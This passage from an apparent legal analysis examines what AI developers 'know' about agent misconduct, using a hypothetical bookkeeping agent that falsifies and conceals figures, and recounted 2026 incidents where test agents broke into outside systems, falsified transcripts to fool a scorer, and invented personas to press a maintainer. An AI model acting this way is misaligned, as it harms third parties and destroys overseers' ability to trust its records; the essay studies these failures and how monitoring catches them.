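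For example, the developer might run a probe on every session and store the scores without looking at them. If it performed like the probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues tried on the Bird Labs model, it would produce 188 genuine flags and about 400,000 false ones. An executive who opened the file would see that the probe had flagged 2% of sessions, the same share it would flag by mistake if the agent were honest. The falsifications would add only about 184 flags to the total, while the number of false alarms would vary by around 600 from month to month by chance, so she could not tell from the total that the agent had falsified anything.

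The scores would still be useful to anyone who followed them up. Checking a random 6,400 of the flagged sessions against the bank statements would give a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified record. Without the scores, the same chance would require checking 300,000 sessions. At the same price per session, using the scores cuts the cost from $50,000 to about $1,100. The unread scores therefore make the developer's failure to find out about the falsifications much harder to excuse, though they do not show that it knew.

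If somebody did open a transcript, the question is what that person understood. *Glossip* suggests that a court could combine access to the file with other evidence, such as an engineer's note about a strange reconciliation, and conclude that the engineer knew. Such cases may be easier to prove than Glossip's was, because company servers often record who opened a file and when. The justices in *Glossip* had to work from a misspelled name on a page of notes.

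### What the model itself "knows"

The model itself may be another source of the company's knowledge. Even if the staff have no idea that an AI agent has falsified a record, the agent's activations may distinguish the true figure from the false one. The probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained depend on such differences. If the law charges Isabella with her agent Bernard's knowledge that the Vermeer was a forgery, perhaps it should charge a developer with what its model internally represents.

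Imputation gives employers and other principals a reason to choose their agents carefully and to make sure that important facts reach them. Without it, they would do better to stay ignorant. The American Law Institute's Restatement makes an exception for an agent who acts against the principal, solely for his own purposes or someone else's. An accountant who is stealing from his employer, for example, can't be expected to report the theft. The exception does not apply when imputation is necessary to protect an outsider who dealt with the principal in good faith, or when the principal knowingly keeps the benefit of what the agent did.

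If a court treated the bookkeeping model as the developer's agent, the exception would probably not protect the developer from the customer's claim. The model resembles the thieving accountant because it deceived its own developer, but it has no bank account, and it is unclear what acting solely for its own purposes would mean. Its falsified reconciliations may even have made the product look better and helped the developer sell it. The customer also dealt with the developer in good faith.

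The developer's better answer is that the model isn't an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another, under the other's control. A model is not a legal person and cannot consent or owe duties of loyalty. A comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025) still finds agency law helpful for describing what can go wrong. Kolt imagines a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website. The user has the same problems as any employer, including how much discretion to allow and how to learn what the agent is doing. But Kolt warns that the usual remedies, such as monitoring, may not work on systems that act at enormous speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. That weakens the case for imputation,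 which assumes the principal can get the agent to report.

It is unclear who the principal would be, because the customer gives the bookkeeping agent its instructions and it works on her accounts. If the model were *her* agent, a rule meant to protect her might deem her to know that her own books were false, and a bank that had relied on them could accuse her of fraud.

Imputing the model's knowledge to the developer would also remove the distinction between a developer that knew about a deception and one that didn't. If the agent misreads $1,080 as $1,800, it has no accurate representation of the figure, so there is nothing to impute. If it falsifies the figure and conceals the change, the developer would automatically "know". The developer would therefore be in the worst legal position for the failures that are hardest to find. It would be strictly liable for them and also accused of dishonesty,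 and it might face punitive damages for something no person had noticed.

Proving what a model represented would also be difficult. The Bird Labs model, for instance, may not have "believed" in its hidden goal when it talked to free users. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a 2023 accident that raises the same difficulty in a simpler system. A driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian and then dragged the trapped person while pulling over. The car's sensors had detected and tracked the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the collision. One part of the system had information that another part didn't act on. A court would have to decide which part counts before it could say what the car "knew".

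### The "Operational Agency" proposal

Mukherjee and Chang accept that a model cannot be a legal agent and do not want to make it a legal person. They propose that courts examine how a system works and treat the results as evidence about the people who built and used it. Its goals would be evidence of their intent, its predictions evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards evidence of how much care they took. They compare this with *Bank of New England*, where the jury could assemble a company's knowledge from scattered pieces.

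The proposal is most convincing on written warnings. Many AI systems score their own outputs for risk or log possible policy violations. If the bookkeeping agent's logs repeatedly warned that a reconciliation might be false, the customer should be able to show those warnings to a jury, as plaintiffs already do with a manufacturer's internal safety reports. Mukherjee and Chang point out that the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* lacked the radios that would have warned them, while a developer with such logs already has the warning. The comparison is fair if the log does not also contain a very large number of false alarms, such as 400,000.

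They go too far when they make a system's predictive abilities "the measure of its creator's constructive knowledge". They would include "embedded knowledge", which is whatever the model absorbed from its training data, though they leave the exact limits to the courts. A large language model has absorbed much of the public internet, so a developer deemed to know every risk described there would be deemed to know nearly every danger anyone has written down. *Borel* requires a manufacturer to know only what an expert in its field would know, which is much less. It also matters whether anybody asked the model. A model might be able to predict, if asked, that agents under pressure to balance accounts will sometimes cheat. That is different from a log showing that it did predict this and nobody acted.

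Deception is a particular problem for the part about intent. Mukherjee and Chang treat a system's goals as the "encoded, operational will" of the people who made it. That is reasonable for software that somebody designed to evade copyright protections, but developers worry about model deception because a model can end up pursuing something they did not choose. If the bookkeeping developer rewarded its agent for balanced accounts and never checked whether the figures were true, the reward is good evidence of carelessness but poor evidence that anyone at the company wanted false books. The model's own warnings are unreliable here too, since an agent that hides a falsified record from the customer may also leave it out of the log.

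## What must a developer do about warning signs, before and after release?

A developer usually has signs that something is wrong with a model long before it has proof. A red-teamer may save a strange transcript, or three customers may complain in the same week. Under the doctrine of inquiry notice, a court can treat a developer that ignores such signs as knowing what a reasonable investigation would have shown.

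That limit matters for AI models because investigations of them often fail. Suppose the bookkeeping developer ignores an odd reconciliation that a careful company would have followed up. If a week's work would have exposed the falsified records, a court can treat the developer as having known about them. If a week's work would probably have turned up nothing, the developer was still careless, but the court can't use the ignored sign to treat it as having known. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging exercise showed that such investigations can fail.

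### The banker's missing fee

New York's highest court applied similar reasoning in the negligent-supervision case that Ramakrishnan cites. Andrew Caspersen, a banker in a division of the investment bank PJT Partners, closed a deal in 2015 that earned the bank $8.1 million. He diverted the fee to his own account with a fake invoice and lost it trading. When back-office staff asked about the fee, he told them that the client would pay after a "stub closing", a second, smaller closing for part of the deal. Nobody challenged him, although there was no stub closing and the bank normally received most of its fee at the main closing even on deals that had one. To replace the money, he used his work e-mail and a genuine document from the bank's files to sell a charitable foundation a fake $25 million investment.

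The foundation sued the bank for negligent supervision. This claim requires that the employer knew or should have known that the employee was prone to the kind of conduct that did the harm, and that it could have controlled him. He must also have acted on the employer's premises or used its resources. The bank argued that "should have known" meant actual knowledge of several similar past acts. The New York Court of Appeals disagreed in *The Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners, Inc* (2023). The majority wrote that an employer cannot escape liability by "shutting its eyes" to what its employees are like, because that would make it "doubly negligent".

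The foundation also alleged that Caspersen had 10 to 15 drinks a day and traded shares obsessively at work. The judges held that these habits alone did not put the bank on notice, because earlier conduct does so only if it is similar to the act that caused the harm, and neither habit is dishonest. But he also lied about the stub closing, and staff who knew the deal should have doubted his story. A reasonable employer would then have investigated and uncovered the theft before he approached the foundation. Russell and Mann (2023), in *Court of Appeals Considers Scope of Employer's Duty of Supervision Over Employee*, describe the lie and the allegation of at least one similar scheme as critical to the decision. The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so it assumed that the allegations were true and did not rule on whether the bank was negligent.

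Judge Singas, who dissented with one colleague, feared "limitless liability" for employers. The majority replied that the notice requirement keeps liability within bounds, but she pointed out that it doesn't limit the number of victims. Her objection is stronger when the defendant is an AI developer. The majority distinguished several cases about gas leaks, floods and other industrial accidents because a single accident can create enormous liability, and a flaw in an agent that runs 20 million sessions a month looks more like one of those accidents than like one dishonest banker.

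### What counts as notice about a model

*Moore* applies only by analogy, because a model is not an employee. But its requirement that the earlier conduct be similar is useful for sorting the warning signs a developer might see.

The closest match to Caspersen's lie would be a red-team transcript in which the bookkeeping agent changes a figure to make the accounts balance, then explains the change by citing a transfer that does not appear on the bank statement. Anyone with the statement could see that the explanation is false. One such finding raised the head of safety's estimate to about 51%, well short of knowledge but far above the 1.3% at which recomputing 300,000 sessions becomes worth the cost. A developer that files the transcript and does nothing is in much the same position as the bank.

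The *Moore* majority noted that an employee who drinks or gambles may need a different kind of oversight from one who shows signs of fraud. Evaluation awareness is more like drinking, because it does not show that the agent falsifies accounts. If a model often recognises tests, its developer should rely less on clean test results and check more real sessions. The sign is more serious if awareness rises sharply between versions and nobody can explain why. It is much more serious if suppressing the awareness makes the agent alter figures, because that is direct evidence of dishonest behaviour.

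Courts have long accepted complaints as notice. *Moore* cites an older New York case in which tenants and visitors had repeatedly complained about a violent building superintendent. One customer's report that her books are wrong most likely reflects an ordinary error, but ten reports of wrong figures that each made the accounts balance form a pattern. The developer will miss that pattern if a different support worker closes each ticket.

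Employees complain too. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly alleging that it presented its products as safer than they were. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints rely on whistleblowers and internal watchdogs to argue that the company should be aware of the dangers. The complaints also raise concerns about agents that deceive their users, and Iowa's suit includes a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. No court has yet tested these allegations. A general warning that the company rushes its testing would be weak notice of falsified accounts, but it would give executives a reason to doubt clean test results.

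It is less clear whether a published finding about another model puts a developer on notice. *Moore* also cites a case in which a plaintiff could use an employee's reputation in the community to show that a railroad should have known he was incompetent, but that reputation concerned a particular man. A paper showing that a competitor's agent falsifies accounts is more like news that bankers sometimes steal. It may justify an inexpensive test, but it is not notice about the developer's own agent. When two systems share an underlying model, as Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 do, evidence about one is also some evidence about the other. A company that builds its agent on another developer's model therefore has good reason to follow what other people discover about that model.

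### Two hundred thousand flags a month

Signals from an automated detector are the hardest to judge because most of them are false alarms. Suppose the bookkeeping developer runs a detector on every session. It catches 80% of the deceptive sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. A slower reviewer then reads the flagged sessions and keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

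| Stage | Sessions left | Falsified sessions among them | Chance that any one is falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions in a month | 20,000,000 | 200 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Flagged by the detector | about 200,000 | 160 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Kept by the second review | about 2,144 | 144 | 1 in 15 |

An engineer looking at one session flagged by both stages should still think it is probably honest. A single flag therefore gives the developer neither actual knowledge of a falsified record nor the belief in a high probability that willful blindness requires. The last row also assumes that the two stages make independent mistakes. If the same features cause false flags at both stages, so that the reviewer keeps 10% of the detector's false flags, about 20,000 sessions remain and only 1 in 140 is falsified.

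The flags are far more informative as a group. If the flaw exists, comparing a random 45 of the 2,144 remaining sessions with the bank statements would give the developer about a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified record. As with the unread probe scores, the developer could also skip the second review and sample the original flags. Checking 3,750 of them would give the same chance for about $625. If those checks found nothing, a developer that had put the chance of the flaw at 10% could lower it to about 0.5%.

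Leaving the flags unread is therefore very hard to defend. The developer would be refusing to spend $625 to find out about a flaw that costs its customers $1 million a month. These facts would also satisfy both parts of inquiry notice, because a reasonable company would have looked and would almost certainly have found falsified records. The developer needs a rule for which flags to read, who reads them and how soon, though it does not have to read every flag the day it arrives. A jury would want to know whether the developer followed its rule.

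Finding out which customers have false books takes more work. Reviewing the 2,144 sessions at ten minutes each would take about 360 hours, or two people working full time for a month, and would identify 144 customers. Neither the developer nor the other 56 customers would know that those customers' records were false.

### When the danger is the user

OpenAI has argued that it could not have known about a danger in a case that concerns a user rather than a model. In April 2025 a gunman at Florida State University killed two people and wounded six. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had advised Phoenix Ikner, the man charged with the shooting, on which gun and ammunition to use and on where and when he would find the most potential victims. One victim's family sued, making what is in substance an inquiry-notice argument. Their complaint, which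 CyberScoop quotes, alleges that Ikner's questions "cumulatively, made it clear there was reason for concern". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the chatbot had given factual answers that were widely available online and had not encouraged anything illegal.

In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the FSU shooting. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The company has also invoked the First Amendment, which a victim's widow says cannot shield its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

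This dispute is about a user's intent, not a model's deception. OpenAI could not examine Ikner before he opened an account and had only his messages to go on. Even if the court accepts OpenAI's argument, the bookkeeping developer could not make much use of it, because that developer built its agent and can run any test on it, examine its activations and retrain it. One similarity is that a message or a reconciliation can look harmless until somebody reads it alongside the others.

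### What real use reveals

Real sessions far outnumber tests, and they should show how the agent behaves when it does not think it is being tested. Suppose a reviewer fully reads 1% of the bookkeeping sessions, or 200,000 a month, and notices half of the falsified records in them. Those sessions will contain about two of the month's 200 falsified records, and the reviewer will catch about one. The chance of catching at least one is 63% in the first month and 95% within three months, compared with 9.5% for the 10,000 tests before release.

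A court could also use these figures to date the developer's constructive knowledge. The chance of at least one discovery passes 50% about three weeks after release. If the court decides that a careful developer would have monitored at this level, it could find that such a developer would more likely than not have known by then. The roughly 140 customers who had false books by that date would have to rely on other arguments, such as careless testing or breach of contract. Customers affected later, after the developer had had a little time to respond, would have a much better claim. The parties would probably argue about how much monitoring was reasonable, since reviewing 5% of sessions would move the date up to the fourth or fifth day.

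After the first discovery, the developer actually knows that its agent has falsified a record, but not how often this happens. Finding one case in a month is consistent with anything from about 5 to 1,100 falsified records that month. The reasonable next step is a larger search, because five false records may require a few telephone calls, while 1,100 may require switching off the feature.

### Sessions the developer cannot see

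All of this assumes the developer can read its customers' sessions. Those sessions contain payrolls, debts and sometimes patients' bills, and many customers would object if strangers read them. But a program that recomputes the figures and reports only whether they match reveals very little. A developer concerned about privacy can use such a program instead of human readers, so privacy doesn't justify skipping the checks.

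Cost is a more serious limit when no such program exists. If a person needed ten minutes to read each session, reviewing 1% of sessions would take more than 200 full-time staff. An AI reviewer would be cheaper, but Hollinsworth and colleagues still call running powerful monitors "a substantial compute burden". They suspect that cost is partly why developers were not using text monitors on some recent agents. Using a probe as a first filter would keep the cost down.

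Some business customers insist on zero-retention contracts, under which the developer deletes their data as soon as the agent has finished. If these customers accounted for 30% of sessions, the developer could still sample 1% of the rest. Its chance of finding a falsified record would fall from 63% to 50% in the first month, and from 95% to 88% within three months. That loss is modest if the agent behaves the same way with all customers, but some hidden behaviour, like the Bird Labs model's, appears only with business customers. If large businesses are the ones that demand zero retention, a developer could sample other customers' sessions for years without seeing such behaviour. The developer could avoid most of this problem by running the check before deleting the data and keeping only the result, or by giving these customers the checking program to run themselves.

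The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, sees no sessions unless it also hosts the model. After release it depends on complaints, published research and whatever users choose to share. A court could hardly fault it for failing to read transcripts it never had. But it knew before release that it would be unable to monitor the model, and *Borel* requires more research into a product that might be more dangerous. It therefore seems fair to expect such a developer to do more testing before release.

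### Warning customers

A developer that knows, or should know, of a danger may have to warn people who already use the product. Under Section 10 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, this duty arises only if the danger to people or property is substantial and the seller either knows of it or reasonably ought to. For the duty to apply, the seller must also be able to identify the people at risk and reach them with a warning they can act on. Those people must be unlikely to know of the danger already, and the risk must be great enough to justify the trouble of warning them. *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (Ross, 2003) reports that the law professors who drafted the Restatement called post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty".

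Section 10 covers injury and property damage, so it fits an agent that manages prescriptions better than one that falsifies accounts. The bookkeeping customers lost only money and would probably have to rely on their contracts. Still, the section's conditions are sensible, and the developer could easily meet them. The developer has every customer's e-mail address, and the customers, who do not know about the falsifications, could recheck their books if warned. Sending the e-mails would cost almost nothing compared with losses of $1 million a month.

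The developer would have to warn customers that the agent sometimes hides discrepancies, and that they should compare each entry with the bank statement. If the warning said only that the agent "may make mistakes", customers might just check that the accounts balance, and the falsified accounts do balance.

According to the official comments on section 10, constantly monitoring a product in use is usually too burdensome to require. A seller may have to investigate if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a new risk, especially a serious one. But makers of prescription drugs and medical devices have a continuing duty to test and monitor. The general rule makes sense for a company that sells freezers and never sees them again. A developer that hosts its own agent handles every session, so its position is closer to a drug company's, at least where its contracts allow it to review those sessions.

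Not every state accepts section 10. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania declined to adopt it in *DeSantis v. Frick Co* (1999), where a valve had ruptured on an industrial freezer that Frick made in 1964, and the escaping ammonia killed a worker. By the time of the accident, the industry had devices that made such ruptures much less likely, but Frick had not told its customers about them. The majority rejected section 10 partly because Pennsylvania required proof that the product was defective when the company sold it. They added that the claim would have failed under section 10 anyway, in part because a fire had destroyed most of Frick's customer records. A dissenting judge would have imposed a duty to warn because Frick belonged to a trade body that had published advice on the danger.

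Even Pennsylvania's narrower rule could cover the bookkeeping agent. The *DeSantis* opinion describes an earlier case in which a helicopter manufacturer learned that an engine it had already sold contained a defective oil pump. It did not tell the owners, and two people died in a crash. The manufacturer had a duty to warn because the pump had been defective from the start. The agent also had its tendency to falsify records from the start, although nobody knew. The same rule would not require a developer to notify customers whenever a newer model had better safeguards.

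Other courts and legislatures have been more open to the duty. New Jersey's product liability statute requires companies to warn about defects they discover after a sale, as Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* explains. The federal district court in New Hampshire found no controlling state precedent but did not think this necessarily ruled out a claim for failing to warn after a sale.

Developers of open-weight models may struggle to find their users. According to the comments on section 10, a seller with no customer records may have no duty to warn, but sellers could use public media when direct contact is impossible. A notice on the model's download page would reach some users and cost very little.

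### When to stop selling

Sometimes no warning is enough. Catherine Lance took the diet drug Redux for several months in 1997 and died in 2004 of a lung disease allegedly caused by the drug. Its label carried a prominent warning about that disease, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its sale. Lance's mother argued that the manufacturer, Wyeth, should not have been selling Redux at all, and she did not complain about the label.

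In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania allowed the claim by four votes to two. The majority described a manufacturer's duty as a continuum from a warning, to a stronger warning, to withdrawing the product once the company knows or should know that nobody should use it. As in *Moore*, the court assumed the allegations were true and did not decide whether Wyeth had been careless.

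The bookkeeping agent falls far short of that threshold. Its falsifications cost customers $1 million a month across 20 million sessions, or five cents a session. If a session saves a customer even a few minutes of work, the agent is still worth using on average, although some customers lose $5,000. The rule in *Lance* would therefore not require the developer to withdraw it. Ordinary negligence might require a lesser step, such as switching off automatic reconciliation until the developer has a fix. An agent that concealed medication errors at the same rate could reach the threshold much sooner.

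Bexis (2014), writing on a blog about drug and device litigation, objected that claims like Lance's are "really frontal assaults on FDA drug approval decisions". That objection is weaker for AI, because no US agency certifies a model as safe and effective before its sale. Kveglis (2026) reports that in September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, requested a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adopts more safety measures. This is much more than *Lance* would support, because *Lance* concerns the sale of a particular product that is too dangerous to use, not the development of products that do not exist yet.

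Withdrawing a model does not prove that the developer should have withdrawn it earlier. Wyeth withdrew the drug Redux in September 1997, a month after the FDA had rejected a petition to ban it. The Pennsylvania judges accepted that new information might have emerged as people used the drug, or that the withdrawal might have been a precaution. A developer that suspends its agent the day after finding a falsified record could make the same argument, unless it had left 200,000 flags unread.

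The judges also distinguished a duty to stop selling a product from a duty to recall what a company has already sold. For a hosted agent the two duties hardly differ, because the developer supplies the agent again in every session and can stop all sessions at once. The developer of an open-weight model can take down its own download page, but people who already have copies can keep running them.

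## What did OpenAI and Anthropic know before their models broke into outside systems in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran code inside its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations, also during tests. Both companies have since published detailed accounts of their incidents, though only OpenAI's describes what its staff saw beforehand. The legal standards can therefore be applied to real events instead of an invented bookkeeping agent.

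The incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer asks a model to break into a simulated target to find out how capable it is. No customer was using the models involved. Most of the harm was unauthorised access, not deception, although some agents falsified records of what they had done. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how companies handle warnings than of how often a product on sale deceives its users.

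### Eight weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents worked in closed environments and installed software through a shared internal server. In May, some began using that server as a message board. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
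| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights over the server | Staff answering an alert traced it to an evaluation, identified the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff found the compromise on July 5, replaced the server and reported the flaw to its maker |
| July 7–8 | Reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8 | OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 |
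| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Nobody noticed |
| July 16–17 | Still had access to the internal server | Hugging Face announced a breach, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–21 | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert on July 19 led staff to the agents. They found the link to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI disclosed it on July 21 |

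OpenAI's July 17 question to Hugging Face is good evidence that nobody handling the matter yet suspected OpenAI's own agents. The earlier record is less favorable to the company, because the staff who answered the June 27 alert had already identified the message board. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance when staff were repairing the server in early July. It conceded that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

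On May 26 agents had also used leaked credentials to write to Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July breach, and it says the internal team noticed the message board and the internet access, not the use of credentials. But anyone who had followed up on those observations might have found that agents were already using other people's accounts at Hugging Face, six weeks before they broke into the company.

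### The records that agents falsified

The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

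Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out the answers, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had done so. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's scorer did not check the transcripts.

That mistaken belief gave the agents a reason to falsify their own records. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined showed a clear interest in tampering, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious experiments, though they could not rule out subtler ones. In the cases they saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scorer, not people. This is less alarming than a plan to deceive OpenAI's staff, but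 the false entries would still mislead staff who read the transcripts to find out what an agent had done.

OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This claim is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied, unless the graders and monitors use different logs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to check it.

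The investigators also could not establish who at OpenAI knew what. OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the evidence dated from July 7 or later. The investigation did not cover the May observations, OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The investigators spent six days on site and could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators reported that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted redactions.

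Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to get through about 1,300 very long transcripts, and could not rule out that the model had misled them. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also disclosed that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

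### Anthropic's open connection

The fault in Anthropic's tests was simpler. Its evaluation partner, Irregular, ran test environments that were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. Anthropic began reviewing old runs on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs by July 24, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest was from April. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code that ran on 15 outside systems.

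Anthropic said neither it nor Irregular had known about the open connection. It acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand, monitoring the runs live or reading the logs more thoroughly could have revealed the problem sooner. The fourth incident, which the first search missed, was older than the others. Anthropic dates it to January 2026 and did not find it for more than six months.

At first Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September 9 it had changed its mind. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results the model had received during its attack, and the copies judged 79% of those results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. The model also admitted possible harm more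 often when told that its answer was a private note (27% of the time, against 13%). Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed from what it said.

It found no attempt by the models to conceal evidence in these four incidents. But one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A court asking what better monitoring would have revealed would therefore need to know which monitor the plaintiff meant.

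Anthropic had some general warnings. It had described milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier system cards, though its pre-release audits did not reveal how severe the problem was. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reviewers had also dismissed some automated flags on training tasks as false positives, which left flawed tasks in use for too long. The company suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

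In a September letter to Anthropic, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) asked whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed anomalies, such as unexpected outbound traffic, before July 23. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs and whose job it was to read them. He had asked about anomalies and earlier warnings to the company in August, and wrote that Anthropic's reply had not fully answered those questions. He also asked whether the three known incidents were the only ones, and a week later Anthropic disclosed a fourth.

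Anthropic has agreed to an independent METR investigation in which its employees may share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers would be able to use internal systems much as staff do. Such access could help answer Casar's questions, because a model's transcript does not record which employees noticed something odd. An October 20 METR review does not provide that information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions.

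### A government tester had the same problem

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began a cybersecurity evaluation on July 25, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. It deliberately left the internet connected so that the agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

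This was clearer deception of real people than anything in the OpenAI or Anthropic tests. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour. Like the companies, the institute admitted a lapse. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

### One set of facts under five standards

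If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, or an organisation that Anthropic's models attacked sued Anthropic, the claimant would first have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care. That could be difficult if the claimant had lost only money. The table does not address that problem or whether the incidents were reportable. It relies on the companies' own accounts, which no court has tested.

| Standard | OpenAI, when it resumed testing on July 7 | Anthropic, before July 23 |
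|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Staff knew that agents had escaped their limits, but not that they would attack Hugging Face | None disclosed |
| Willful blindness | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Imputed knowledge | The company knows what its responders knew, whatever its leaders knew | Nothing to impute, unless someone saw the traffic |
| Inquiry notice | Probably from June 27, and more clearly from July 5 | Not on the disclosed facts |
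| Reasonable care | Open to serious argument | Strong case that it fell short |

Whether OpenAI had **actual knowledge** depends on how specific the fact has to be. By July 5 its staff knew that agents in its tests had taken over an internal server. They learned of the break-in at Hugging Face only after Hugging Face announced it on July 16, and first found evidence on July 20 that their own agents were involved. A claim that required actual knowledge of that attack while it was happening would fail.

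Willful blindness fits neither company well. On June 27 the staff advised letting the run continue. That looks bad now, but they had investigated the alert first, and nothing published suggests that they thought an outside attack was highly probable. In July they replaced the server and told its maker about the flaw, so they weren't avoiding the facts. Recklessness is a closer question, because the responders knew of some risk and let the test go on. The answer would depend on how serious they thought the risk was, so their messages from that day could matter more than the published timeline.

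Imputation hurts OpenAI the most. OpenAI may be right about what its leaders understood, but responding to alerts was the responders' job, so what they learned counts as the company's knowledge. The Uniform Commercial Code's test of reasonable routines would probably lead to the same result. OpenAI had six weeks to get the May observation to whoever approved the July 7 restart, and ten days to pass on the June finding.

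Hugging Face would need to combine different employees' knowledge only to prove broader knowledge, for example that the agents were working together and kept finding new ways out, so repairing one server would not stop them. The May team, the June responders and the July responders may each have known part of that. Under *Bank of New England*, a court could combine what they knew. The D.C. Circuit would instead ask whether the company's structure had kept its employees from sharing information. OpenAI plans to define which teams must join an incident response and who may stop a test, which suggests that those responsibilities had been unclear.

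**Inquiry notice** depends on what a reasonable investigation would have shown before the restart. It could not have uncovered the plan to attack Hugging Face, because the agents did not find the credentials they used until July 10. It could well have uncovered the agents' tendency toward such conduct, since agents had already broken into one system and often stated in their reasoning that they were cheating. Under the reasoning in *Moore*, similar earlier conduct is enough. The outside investigators reconstructed a much larger episode in six days on site, so a proper investigation might have delayed the restart by days or a few weeks.

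The case against Anthropic under the same standard is weak. OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 gave Anthropic a reason to investigate, and it did so within two days. The dismissed flags concerned training tasks that rewarded cheating, which is quite different from a model attacking a stranger's database. That conclusion would change if someone at Anthropic had seen unexplained traffic in April. It might also change if only Irregular had seen the traffic, because Irregular was testing on Anthropic's behalf.

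**Reasonable care** does not depend on an earlier warning, so the standard applies to Anthropic. Someone could have tried opening a website from inside the supposedly offline environment without suspecting the models of anything. Anthropic could reply that it knew what to search for only because OpenAI had gone first. That helps explain why nobody had searched the transcripts, but not why nobody had tested the connection. Anthropic could also argue that Irregular was at fault, which might divide the damages without clearing Anthropic.

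OpenAI has a stronger defense on reasonable care than on imputation. It closed the security holes it knew about, and the agents escaped through one nobody knew about. Hugging Face would reply that unknown holes are the reason to have a second safeguard. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of its internal coding agents but had not generally extended that monitoring to research tests. It says its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

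Few defendants volunteer such direct evidence that a precaution would have worked. But OpenAI expanded the system after the attack, when it knew what to look for. American courts generally do not accept later improvements as proof of negligence, though a plaintiff may use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the company denies that it was.

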